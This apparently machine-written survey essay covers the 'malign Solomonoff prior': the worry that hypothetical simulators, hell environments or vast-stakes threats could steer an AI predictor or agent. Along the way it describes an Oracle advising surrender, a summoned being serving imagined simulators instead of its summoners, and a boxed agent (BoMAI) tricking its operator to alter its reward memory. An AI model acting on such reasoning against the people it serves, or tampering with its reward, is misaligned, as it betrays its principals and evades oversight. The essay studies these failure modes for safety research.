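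The Solomonoff distribution does not take into account that its user makes predictions. Before any evidence comes in, it does not favor observations made near a mind or a machine over observations from inside a star or a random cloud of dust. The honest hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the sensor is next to a mind or a machine. Simulators who want to influence decisions target only decision-makers, so their hypothesis needs few of these bits. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it and has to run on something, so we would not penalize the honest hypothesis for having to specify this.

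Suppose that, in the invented table, 20 of the 100 bits for locating the sensor establish only that its data go to a predictor. Someone who takes this for granted would leave those bits out. The honest hypothesis would then take 230 bits, making it 15 bits shorter than its rival instead of 5 bits longer.

Wyeth calls the user's world Predictoria and the simulators' world Adversaria, and he quotes an argument by Wei Dai in which both have the same laws but different starting conditions. Adversaria runs a trillion copies of Predictoria, each with hidden machines that can intervene at crucial moments. Specifying a copy requires the shared laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to the copy. Specifying the real Predictoria requires the laws, its own starting conditions and a pointer to the right planet. If the corresponding parts have similar lengths, each copy has about the same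 weight as the original, and together the copies far outweigh it.

Running more copies isn't enough by itself to increase their total weight, though. Picking one copy out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, so if the pointer has to do that, all the copies together weigh about as much as a single copy would without those extra bits. In the comments on his post, Wyeth likewise denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies the weight by a trillion. The simulators benefit if copies fill so much of their universe that even a short pointer is likely to land on one.

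The simulators' advantage also shrinks the longer they go without acting, because a full description of their hypothesis includes the moment of the intervention, and moments with short descriptions become rarer over time. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But it learns this slowly, and fear of Adversaria could affect its forecasts for many years, especially around important moments.

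Wyeth lists many other conditions. Adversaria has to be simple, and life has to evolve there fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be too long. Its inhabitants need a lot of computing power and a strong interest in other possible worlds, and they may have to coordinate with rivals in worlds they can't fully simulate. Predictoria has to be computable and able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the distribution "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

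Some of the conditions also depend on what other civilisations do. Xu observes that if all civilisations distrust the Solomonoff distribution, nobody will use it for important decisions, so nobody will gain anything by steering it. This argument would fail if even a few civilisations with enough computing power started using a close approximation before they noticed the problem.

### The same problem without program lengths

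In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) does without the Solomonoff distribution and starts from the ordinary worry that we might live in a simulation. He imagines that humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that always gives its honest best forecast. During a dispute with an alien civilisation, the humans ask it whether their President will approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and whether the President will approve if they give in.

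By normal calculations, the humans would win the war and be glad of it. But the Oracle reasons that a moment like this is rare in the real world, whereas someone could easily simulate it millions of times by including only the Oracle and what it observes. It concludes that it is probably in such a simulation. The most likely reason for running one is to influence Oracles in the real world, and the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. They would therefore show the Oracle a President who is pleased if it advises surrender and disappointed if it advises war. The Oracle forecasts these reactions, and as a result the real humans give up their planets.

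Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities. Suppose the Oracle puts the chance of being in a simulation at 99%, and expects the simulators to reward surrender every time and war never. In the real world, war would lead to approval with a probability of 95% and surrender with a probability of 10%. The forecasts are then

war: 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · 0.95 ≈ 1%

surrender: 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 0.10 ≈ 99%

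Now suppose a good outcome is worth a million units in the real world, where the future of many planets depends on it, and one unit in a short simulation. War then has an expected value of 9,500 units, and surrender about 1,001. People who care about how much depends on their decision should therefore go to war, even if they accept the Oracle's probabilities.

Large stakes favor the ordinary choice here, unlike in Pascal's mugging, where they count against it. This argument could fail, because simulators who rule a huge universe might offer rewards larger than anything in ours. Matolcsi replies that decisions in that huge universe would then matter even more, so acting as though one's world is real is still the better policy overall. The argument also requires people to weigh each world by its importance, which a system that outputs only probabilities doesn't do for them.

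The Oracle and the humans may also disagree about the probabilities. A farmer who loses his home in the surrender could point out that simulators who care only about the Oracle would have no reason to simulate him in detail. His experience is evidence against the Oracle's theory, but the Oracle can't observe it and can conclude that he doesn't exist.

Program lengths matter again if the universe is infinite. There are then infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so comparing their numbers makes no sense without some way of weighting them. The Solomonoff distribution provides one by weighting each moment according to the length of a description of its universe and of the moment's place in it. Simulators then need only a single copy with a sufficiently short description, rather than millions of copies. Matolcsi believes that the two arguments are otherwise the same,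 and that probably neither will matter in practice for some time, because a truthful Oracle would be hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

### Hypotheses framed from the agent's own viewpoint

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, disagrees that the problem is confined to an uncomputable ideal. In a review posted under Xu's essay, she blames *cartesian* hypotheses, which refer directly to the agent's own actions and observations. Turning a theory of physics into such a hypothesis requires a *bridge rule* that specifies which physical events are the agent's observations. In the invented table, the 100 bits for locating the sensor are the honest hypothesis's bridge rule. The simulators' hypothesis outweighs the honest one if they can make its bridge rule short enough.

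She illustrates this with a story about a being of godlike intelligence who wakes up in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards have summoned the being to save their world, and she wants to help whoever summoned her. She soon understands the world's simple laws completely, but they don't explain why she is herself and not a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea. A simulation would explain it, because simulators who wanted to influence her would present her point of view in a part of their universe that is easy to describe. She concludes that the simulators are her real summoners and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

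The argument requires only that the agent prefers simple explanations, uses cartesian hypotheses and is intelligent enough to work out what simulators might want. It doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff induction. Any powerful learner needs to prefer simplicity, so Kosoy expects the problem to affect learners that penalise slow programs, and neural networks too. She acknowledges that the argument is informal and leaves the mathematics to future work.

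One reader replied that no theory about simulators would ever persuade him to stab his family, because concrete attachments outweigh abstract arguments. He suggested building an AI that looks for plans that seem good in every respect, or stops to ask when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that people already cut each other open in surgery for the patient's good, and that some do strange things because they believe in heaven and hell. Kosoy also argued that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never act. If it ignored conflicts below some threshold, the simulation hypotheses would still prevail, because they are astronomically more probable from a cartesian viewpoint.

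Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, proposes the name *metacosmology* for the study of what such simulators would be like. Its questions would be which simple mathematical laws produce universes with intelligent life, what the minds in those universes tend to want, and how many resources their civilisations have. The answers would give a probability distribution over specific simulation hypotheses. An agent that knows no metacosmology may suspect that it is in a simulation, but it can't tell what the simulators would reward, so the suspicion gives it no particular reason to act differently.

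Kosoy considers keeping an AI ignorant of metacosmology a poor defence, because it fails once the AI is intelligent enough to work the subject out. She suggests that people might use metacosmology themselves to design an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, though she expects this to be very difficult. Knowing metacosmology could also be dangerous, because potential simulators can blackmail someone who knows what they want, so people would have to commit in advance to refusing blackmail.

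Such a commitment is harder to build into an agent whose forecasts are already wrong. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter suggested that a better decision theory would let the agent refuse to cooperate with simulators. Another replied that, to the agent, malign hypotheses are simply beliefs about the world, and it needs beliefs to choose any action. If its model predicts disaster for every action but one, it can't set that prediction aside without another belief to replace it. Kosoy concludes that a robust defence probably has to remove the agent's viewpoint from the hypotheses, which is one aim of her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism.

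## Whether any prior is the correct one

Hell environments and simulators influence an agent through their weight in its prior, and that weight depends on the reference machine. If there were a correct machine, we could show that an agent that puts 99% of its weight on a hell environment is making a mistake. Some people think there is such a machine, or at least a family of natural ones. Others think a prior is a personal starting point and no prior is correct. The cryptographer Wei Dai doubts that the weights are beliefs at all.

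### A search for the natural machine

The physicist Markus Müller starts *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) from an example in which a coin is tossed a million times, giving a string s. On an ordinary machine, almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits prints s, so s has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its input starts with 0, and otherwise passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine. This second machine is still universal, but it gives s a probability of at least one half. The first probability seems the better answer, but both machines are equally valid under the theory.

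However, some machines are easier to imitate than others. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, while the ordinary machine has to read all of s before it can imitate the rigged one. Müller therefore proposed weighting machines by how easily others imitate them. After a machine reads part of its input, it processes the rest as a different machine would, so feeding it random bits produces a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each universal machine, that share could serve as the machine's natural weight. Google originally ranked web pages in a similar way, by how often someone clicking on random links would land on them.

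One could then use these weights to average the distributions of all machines. Suppose an ordinary machine needs 50 bits to imitate one that favors a particular threat. If the walk had worked as hoped, the machine favoring the threat might have received a weight of around 2^(−50), and the threat itself a probability not much higher. With bounded rewards, a threat that improbable matters only when the agent's options are almost tied.

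But the walk doesn't settle down. Müller proved this with a series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The i-th machine reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. Every machine in the series is universal because this exit always exists, but the probability of taking it is ½ at the first machine, ¼ at the second, ⅛ at the third, and so on. The probability of never taking it is

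½ · ¾ · ⅞ · … ≈ 0.29

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has a 29% chance of never returning there. In the long run, the probability of finding the walk at any particular machine shrinks to zero, so there are no natural weights for the machines.

The walk does settle down when it is limited to some smaller collections of machines. In one of Müller's examples, a certain word in the input resets every machine to the same universal machine. This guarantees that the walk spends a share of its time at that machine, but someone has to choose the word and the machine.

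Müller also proved that no such collection can be the only natural one. If we relabel the outputs of all the machines in a working collection by some computable rule that swaps strings one for one, the machines imitate one another exactly as before. The new collection therefore works just as well, but the probabilities now belong to different strings. Relabelling is hard to rule out because we have to choose some way to encode the world as strings. A description of the gas in a box, for example, could list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and neither order is more natural.

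Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, and he argues for the wider claim only informally. The objection that most relabellings are complicated and that we should allow only simple ones is circular, because Müller was trying to define "simple".

### Whether any ordinary language will do

Perhaps we don't need a single natural machine, and any programming language without deliberate oddities is good enough. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) tests this idea with two short Python programs. The first, about 20 characters long, prints 0 forever. The second, about 65 characters long, prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. A Python user who has seen ten 0s should therefore expect another 0. But in a language with a basic instruction for "ten 0s, then 1s", the second program would be the shorter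 one.

Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word *grue*. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler to us than "all emeralds are grue" because we started with a language that has a word for green.

Matolcsi (2026) has a more practical complaint in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. Suppose a friend tells Matolcsi there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. This estimate is reasonable on a universal machine whose language includes Bigfoot in that room as a basic term. Matolcsi has to decide now whether to go in, without the unlimited evidence that would make all machines agree.

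Choosing Python because the laws of physics seem to fit into a fairly short Python program would count the same evidence twice, once in choosing the prior and again when the agent updates. This does little harm to a predictor, because with enough data it would reach much the same forecasts even if its prior were based on an odd machine. An agent that acts can't rely on data to correct its prior in this way, because evidence about physics has no bearing on a threat that the agent never tests.

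Program lengths also differ between ordinary languages, and they are easy to misjudge even within one language. Neth's second program shrinks from 65 characters to about 35 if it prints a ready-made string of ten 0s before it starts printing 1s. At eight bits per character, this saves about 240 bits.

An ordinary language is a plausible answer to the dogmatic prior, but not to the other problems. It hardly matters whether the clause about punishment takes 30 bits or 300 when the threat is untested and rewards are bounded. Small differences in length matter much more with simulators, because ten bits can decide whether they control the forecast. No choice of language helps with vast stakes, because de Blanc's theorem applies to all of them.

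### Results that hold on every machine

Another option is to count only results that don't depend on the choice of universal machine. Müller's *Law without law* (2017) builds a theory of physics on algorithmic probability and picks the machine arbitrarily, relying on the invariance theorem. McQueen and Müller state the restriction explicitly in *Realism about the external world* (2026), an adversarial collaboration in which they work together to find out exactly where they disagree.

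Müller defends Algorithmic Idealism. On this view, a string of bits completely describes a person at a given moment, and algorithmic probability gives the objective chance of each possible next bit. The theory doesn't assume an external world, but it predicts that people will usually seem to live in one. McQueen, who believes in an external world, objects that it is unclear what the "selves" are that these chances apply to.

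The theory's statistical claims are only those that hold on every universal machine. One has to choose a machine at the start and keep it, since switching machines at every step would allow any prediction one likes. To show how close the machines are, McQueen and Müller compare them with two coins, one fair and one slightly biased. If the biased coin lands heads 51% of the time, the ratio of the two coins' probabilities for a run of heads grows by 2% with every toss and reaches about 400 million after 1,000 heads. For two universal machines, the ratio of their probabilities for a string never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the string is.

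The theory can therefore predict that after a long enough run of 1s, the next symbol will almost certainly be a 1, but it can't determine how long the run must be. McQueen and Müller also apply it to *Boltzmann brains*, which are brains assembled by random fluctuations, complete with false memories. In some cosmological models, they far outnumber ordinary observers, which suggests that you are probably one and about to disintegrate. Algorithmic Idealism predicts that your life will go on as usual, however many such brains there are, because an ordinary future is easier to compress given your present state.

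This approach gives an agent very little guidance about untested threats. There is no machine-independent reason to obey or disobey a hell environment. The environment may have negligible weight on one machine, but Leike and Hutter's theorem provides another on which obeying is the only optimal action. More data doesn't settle the matter, because the agent never tests the threat while it obeys.

### Priors as personal assumptions

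Neth argues that even for prediction, agreement between machines is of little use to anyone who has to compute the forecasts. Defenders of the Solomonoff distribution usually face two objections, that it depends on the machine and that nobody can compute it. They reply to the first that the forecasts of different machines *converge*. Every Solomonoff distribution gives some probability to whatever the others give some probability, and a theorem from 1962 shows that two such priors will almost surely come to agree about everything. They reply to the second that one can *approximate* the distribution, for example by ending the search for short programs after a fixed time.

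The two replies don't work together. A usable approximation has to be computable, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence. His proof uses the device from earlier that always prints the symbol the predictor rates less likely. If the predictor gave the device's whole output a positive probability, it would eventually give each correct next symbol a probability close to one, but the symbol the device prints never has a probability above one half. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies.

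For example, suppose one predictor treats every symbol as the toss of a fair coin, so it gives an endless row of 0s a probability of zero. A second predictor puts half its weight on the endless row and half on the fair coin. If both see nothing but 0s, the second predictor's weight on the endless row is 1,024/1,025 after ten symbols and keeps approaching 1, while the first predictor's stays at zero. Their disagreement about whether the 0s will ever end grows towards the maximum, even though they see the same evidence. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, the first prior must also give positive probability to this kind of polarisation.

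Those two predictors are very crude. Neth shows that approximations are not guaranteed to agree, but not that two sensible ones would disagree in practice. One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but they would then share an assumption about the world beyond computability, and a universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. A defender could also say that the uncomputable distribution is still her prior and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior.

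None of this bothers *subjective* Bayesians, who think a prior expresses personal assumptions. The statistician Leonard Savage, who held this view, accepted that honest people who communicate freely may still disagree. The drawback is that subjective Bayesians can't tell Matolcsi's friend that 50% for Bigfoot is simply wrong. They can only ask whether it fits his other beliefs, given how many rooms he has looked into without finding Bigfoot.

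On this view, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior isn't making a mistake when it obeys an imaginary imperative, because its actions follow from its assumptions. Its designers may have made a mistake if they gave it a prior they don't share. They can compare its assumptions with their own before they switch it on, but they can't appeal to a correct prior to decide between them.

### Weights as a measure of concern

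In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four things that the weights on possible worlds could mean:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one we are in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much we care about each one.

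All four readings seem arbitrary to Dai. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but the Solomonoff distribution contains information about which machine someone chose, and he asks where that information came from. Evolution may have built some knowledge into our genes, but then evolution's own prior would need explaining. He leans towards the fourth reading because values, unlike beliefs, are allowed to be arbitrary.

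This reading is possible because expected value multiplies each world's weight by the utility there, and only the product affects what the agent does. Suppose an agent can obey or refuse a demand from a strange world. In the last two rows of this table, the strange world has twice the weight and half the utility:

| Action | Ordinary world | Strange world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 6 |
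| Refuse | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 6.4 |
| Obey, after the change | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 6 |
| Refuse, after the change | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 6.4 |

The new weights add up to 1.2. Dividing them by 1.2 turns them back into probabilities and lowers both totals by the same factor, so the agent still refuses. The same is true of any other choice. Someone who sees only the agent's actions therefore can't tell whether it considers the strange world twice as likely or cares twice as much about what happens there.

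Some remedies for Pascal's mugging do depend on how one divides the product into weight and stake. Suppose a world has a weight of 10^(−21) and a stake of 10^30 units. A rule that ignores probabilities below 10^(−20) would discard it. If the weight were a hundred times larger and the stake a hundred times smaller, the rule would keep it, although an agent without the rule would act the same way in both cases. A ceiling on utility has the same problem.

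Bets measure belief on its own only if the prize is worth the same in every world. Matolcsi points out that ten dollars is worth very little after hyperinflation, so a bet in dollars is a poor measure of how likely someone thinks hyperinflation is. A better prize might be a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. This works for questions about inflation or rain, but if the question is whether we live in a simulation, we have to ask whether the planet would appear inside or outside it. AIXI avoids the issue because it is defined to count a reward of 1 equally in every world, which is itself a choice about how much to care about each world.

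One reader objected that if the weights are a matter of preference, he could choose to care only about worlds where everything goes his way. Dai answered that people don't care only about those worlds, and that rational people act on the values they have. He asked whether the reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone convinced him that every possible world is real. If not, the reader already cares more about simple worlds. The reader thought this was a good point but said that wishful thinking had always failed when he tried it, which suggested to him that only one simple world is real.

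Another difficulty is that even ordinary expectations, such as expecting rain tomorrow, would become a matter of what one cares about. Matolcsi, who also prefers to think in terms of decisions, has a partial answer. He describes expecting something as betting one's time on thinking through its consequences, and being surprised as having bet on the wrong possibility. He still uses probabilities for everyday questions, but when asked how likely it is that we live in a simulation, he asks what decision depends on the answer.

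If Dai's reading is right, no world in the prior is imaginary, and a demand from a strange world may be a real claim on the agent. A hell environment would exist alongside our world, and a version of the agent there could escape endless zero reward only by obeying. An agent with the dogmatic prior would care a hundred times more about what happens there than about all the worlds without the threat. Most of us would find those values terrible, but evidence couldn't correct them as it could a false belief. An agent that cares very little about the world where the mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3 victims live could refuse to pay without believing that he is lying.

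The reading is less helpful for forecasting. Someone using a predictor wants to know what a particular camera will record, and how much anyone cares about other worlds is irrelevant to that.

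## Narrowing or reweighting the set of possible worlds

Even if no prior is correct, an agent's designer has to choose one, and some are safer than others. The designer could keep most of Solomonoff's scheme but lower the weight of the worlds that cause trouble, or leave them out. But any such change also lowers the weight of some ordinary worlds, and an agent in one of those will learn more slowly or not at all.

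### A charge for running time

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, which Daniel Filan and colleagues later improved, penalises a program's running time as well as its length. In a simple version, a program that is L bits long and takes t steps to print the observations gets a weight of

2^(−L) / t

Doubling the running time then costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

In the invented table of program lengths, the simulators' program was 5 bits shorter than the honest one and led by 32 to 1. If it also took a thousand times as many steps, the speed prior would penalize it by about 10 bits more than the honest program, which would then lead by about 31 to 1. The simulators' program may well be slower, since it has to run their whole world as well as their forecasts of ours. But the honest program also has to run a whole universe, and the simulators might find a quicker way to forecast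 what one camera will record, in which case the speed prior could help them.

The effect on vast stakes is clearer. A program that simulates N people takes at least N steps, which divides its weight by at least N. Multiplying that weight by the N lives at stake gives at most 2^(−L), so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, as with Hanson's leverage penalty. This works only if the agent cares about people whom the program has to simulate. If the agent's utility is a number on a screen, a program can make it vast in few steps by printing a short expression for 3↑↑↑↑3.

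Untested threats survive almost unchanged, because a hell environment is quick to compute.

The speed prior makes it harder to learn about worlds that take a lot of computation, and ours may be one of them. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* points out that the laws of physics don't seem to be more complex than necessary in order to save computation. If large quantum computers are possible, nature does far more computation than a photorealistic imitation of it would need. The obvious way to simulate 300 qubits (the units of a quantum computer) on an ordinary reference machine requires tracking 2^300 numbers. The speed prior could therefore divide the weight of a world where such a computer works by as much as 2^300, and the agent would need up to 300 bits of evidence to make up for it.

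Limiting computation usually makes the agent computable, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research program, notes that such agents are typically still far too slow to run. It also mentions recent work that connects the difficulty of finding short, fast programs with *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which modern cryptography depends on.

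### A charge for memory

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, penalise memory instead. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. BoMAI cares only about its reward in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. Any effects it has outside the room therefore come too late to change that reward, so an agent that understood this would have no reason to seek power outside.

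But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work. It could conclude that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number in the computer's memory, which could still change after the door opens. If it believed the second hypothesis, it might try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that would alter the memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, so the prior has to favor the first.

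Cohen and colleagues do this by giving each program two work tapes. During an episode, the program can use only a short tape with ℓ cells. Between episodes it can use an unlimited tape, but it can't output anything. Apart from a further penalty for complicated programs, the weight is proportional to

β^(ℓ + log₂ S)

where S is the number of internal states of the program's Turing machine and β is a number between 0 and 1. A program that tracks how the outside world changes during an episode has to do so on the short tape. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can leave that work until later and get by with fewer cells. If β is one thousandth, ten extra cells divide a program's weight by 10^30.

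They prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor who sometimes takes over, and that it relies on the mentor less and less. This assumes that the prior gives positive weight to the true world and to the mentor's policy. The safety theorem concerns *benign* worlds, in which the reward doesn't depend on what the agent's current actions cause outside. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches one that, from some episode on, the most probable world is always benign. BoMAI plans using only that world, so from then on it has no reason to interfere outside.

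The safety theorem also assumes that every sufficiently accurate world that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. This is plausible, since modelling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone, but nobody has proved it. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median on the public leaderboard. The widest layer had 8 units for a pendulum described by three variables, and 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24. However, an easier version of the walking task also had 24 variables and needed only 400 units, so the size of the network also depends on the task's difficulty. They acknowledge that they found no data for a direct test, which would add an outside world to a model of the same room.

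The theorem also doesn't give the number of episodes BoMAI needs before its model is reliably benign. A smaller β makes the eventual result more probable, but it also lowers the true world's weight relative to every world that needs less memory. BoMAI then needs more evidence to rule out those worlds.

The memory penalty does little to reduce the weight of other strange worlds. A world that stops all reward after a forbidden action needs about one extra cell to record that the agent has taken it. A simulated civilisation could run on the unlimited tape between episodes, as long as whatever it needed during the next episode fitted on the short tape.

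### A prior without traps

Hell environments disappear if the prior contains only worlds without traps. This restriction is common in learning theory, partly because it makes efficient algorithms possible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of worlds with a small number of states in which the agent can always get back to where it was. If a prior allows traps, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. This is true even if the prior contains only a small number of deterministic worlds.

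Giving every trap zero weight brings back the zero-prior problem. An agent with this prior can't learn that a real cliff is a trap, however many climbers it sees fall. All its remaining hypotheses include a way back, so it may treat stepping off the edge as an experiment that wastes a little time.

Other agents' memories are also a problem, because if the agent cheats someone who never forgets it, the agent can't return to the earlier situation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that allowing the agent to erase memories would break conventional learning theory in other ways. The small worlds for which efficient algorithms exist are also too simple to describe reality, and priors over them usually don't favor simple hypotheses.

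Removing traps doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only after the agent types the right 40-digit binary password, and a wrong attempt returns the agent to the start. The agent will need about 550 billion attempts on average. Yet the password adds only about 40 bits to the description of the world, and an agent that knew it could collect the reward after about 40 keystrokes. So no agent can be guaranteed to learn quickly in every world that has a short description and no traps.

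A prior that excludes traps can still contain, for each possible password, a world where entering that password earns a reward. Testing one password rules out only that world, so the agent can waste a great deal of time pursuing rewards that don't exist. Excluding traps also doesn't help a pure predictor, which takes no actions and so can't fall into traps of its own.

### A steeper penalty per bit

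*Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* considers a predictor used as a guardrail to forecast the risks of plans that other systems produce. If every hypothesis about agents who want to mislead the user consists of an honest model of the world plus a goal, and the goal adds just one bit, then the misleading hypothesis has half the weight of the honest one. That is far too much for a safety device, and a steeper penalty for length would reduce the misleading hypothesis's influence.

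At temperature T, a program of L bits has a weight proportional to 2^(−L/T). At a temperature of one third, each extra bit divides the weight by 8 instead of 2, so the misleading hypothesis, which is one bit longer than the honest one, falls from one half to one eighth of the honest one's weight. The term "temperature" comes from physics, where lowering the temperature concentrates a system in its lowest-energy states.

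| Factor per bit | Relative weight of a strange world 1 bit longer than the honest one | Lead of a strange world 5 bits shorter than the honest one | Error bound for a 100-bit truth, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 32 to 1 | 69.3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1,024 to 1 | 138.6 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 32,768 to 1 | 207.9 |
| 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 10^15 to 1 | 693.1 |

The steeper penalty therefore helps only if the strange worlds have longer programs than the honest hypothesis, and according to the malign-prior argument they don't. In the invented table for that argument, the simulators' program was 5 bits shorter, so a factor of 8 per bit would increase its lead from 32 to 32,768. Similarly, on a machine that favors a threat by 100 to 1, the steeper penalty would raise those odds to a million to one.

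Learning also becomes slower, though by less than the last column suggests. The new weights add up to much less than one, so rescaling them gives every program some weight back. If no program is shorter than 20 bits, the bound of 207.9 falls to at most about 180. Very simple worlds become easier to learn, and complex ones harder. Some data sets that would have been just large enough to identify the truth will now be too small.

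A steeper penalty on program length has a less obvious problem. The Solomonoff distribution sums over programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit, which makes the sum independent of how we divide the programs. If we split a program into two versions, each one bit longer, each version has ½ of the original weight and the total stays the same. If each extra bit instead divided the weight by 8, each version would have ⅛ of the original weight, and the hypothesis would lose three quarters of its weight because of a change in notation.

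One problem with a steeper penalty on program length is that it makes worlds with chance events much less probable. Twenty fair coin tosses have 2^20 possible results, and a program needs about 20 extra bits to specify one of them. If each extra bit divides a program's weight by the usual factor of 2, all these programs together weigh as much as the program without the tosses, since 2^20 · 2^(−20) = 1, so randomness is not penalized. With a factor of 8, they together weigh only 2^20 · 8^(−20) times as much, or about one trillionth. One could exempt random bits from the penalty, but then someone has to decide which bits are random and which belong to the program.

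Laws of physics also often have many equivalent formulations, for instance in different coordinate systems. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* describes a way to recover most of their combined weight. A program can run all the versions, rank the outputs from most to least common, and pick one. If a tenth of the versions give the right output, it is among the first ten on the list, so picking it takes only a few bits. This takes an enormous amount of computation, which the prior doesn't penalise. The method works only for exact equivalences and not for outputs that involve chance.

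Lowering the temperature also makes the forecasts less reliable as measures of risk. Suppose a predictor puts a risk at 5% because one longer program predicts an accident and one shorter program doesn't. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 1 to 19 to 1 to 361, so the predicted risk falls to about 0.3% without any new evidence. The choice of reference machine also matters more, since a 10-bit difference in program length between two machines now changes the weights by a factor of about a million instead of a thousand. A guardrail that is overconfident for these reasons could be worse than one that gives strange hypotheses some weight.

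### Describing the world from outside

Kosoy and Alexander Appel change what a hypothesis describes. Their theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, is an attempt to do without the bridge rules that make honest hypotheses so long. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains how it works:

1. A hypothesis describes the universe from outside, without mentioning the agent's camera or eyes. It also covers what every computer program would output, and how those outputs are connected to physical events. For example, the number on a computer's screen is the output of the program it is running.
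2. The agent works out which programs the universe is running. The universe runs a program if it would look different had the program's output been different.
3. The agent knows its own source code, so it can check whether the universe runs that code, and with what inputs. The inputs are histories of observations and actions.
4. Those inputs are what the hypothesis predicts the agent will observe.

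The agent tests whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room by imagining its program raising the left hand in response to a red room, and then raising the right hand instead. If the universe looks different in the two cases, it runs the program with that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. Where a hypothesis leaves something open, it contains a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one.

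Without bridge rules, a hypothesis no longer has to specify where the agent is, because the agent finds itself by looking for its own code. In the invented table, the honest hypothesis would no longer need the 100 bits for locating the sensor, which would bring it down to 150 bits. If the rival also no longer needed the 40 bits for its output channel, it would come to 205 bits, 55 more than the honest hypothesis. However, the rival needs 78 of those bits only because the simulators can't target everyone. If they could, it might need only 127 bits and lead again. Removing the bridge rules therefore takes away one large advantage of the simulators but doesn't guarantee that they lose.

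Physicalism also lowers the prior probability of worlds that treat the agent as special. Kosoy gives the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera. If the AI's hypotheses are about its own observations, "the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black" is only slightly more complicated than "the laws stay the same". As a law about particles and fields, the first hypothesis would be extremely contrived, because it would have to single out one camera. The same reasoning should count against a hell environment, since a law that punishes one agent for turning left has to describe that agent and what counts as turning left.

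The number of copies doesn't matter either. Kosoy argues that there is no clear way to count copies of a program. Two servers in different rooms may seem like two copies, but it is much less clear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors is running one copy or two. A universe that runs the agent a trillion times with the same input therefore counts no more than one that runs it once, so simulators gain nothing by adding identical copies. The agent also doesn't take responsibility for what its program does if someone starts it with made-up memories, because it considers only histories in which the universe has run it at every earlier stage.

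The theory restricts what an agent can value. An agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal it. Since the agent prepares for the worst case, it can't usefully prefer that a program doesn't run. Its preferences must satisfy what Kosoy calls the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more programs can never make things worse. The agent therefore can't prefer that fewer programs simulate suffering. Kosoy describes the principle as the strangest and most controversial part of the theory.

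The mathematics precisely defines these hypotheses and the *bridge transform*, the procedure for determining which programs a universe runs. The monotonicity principle follows from how the transform works. But as of the interview, Kosoy and Appel had not proved any bounds on the agent's losses or defined a specific simplicity prior for it. Kosoy expected to be able to show at least that if an agent can find out which universe it is in through an experiment that causes it no loss, it will do as well as if it had known from the start.

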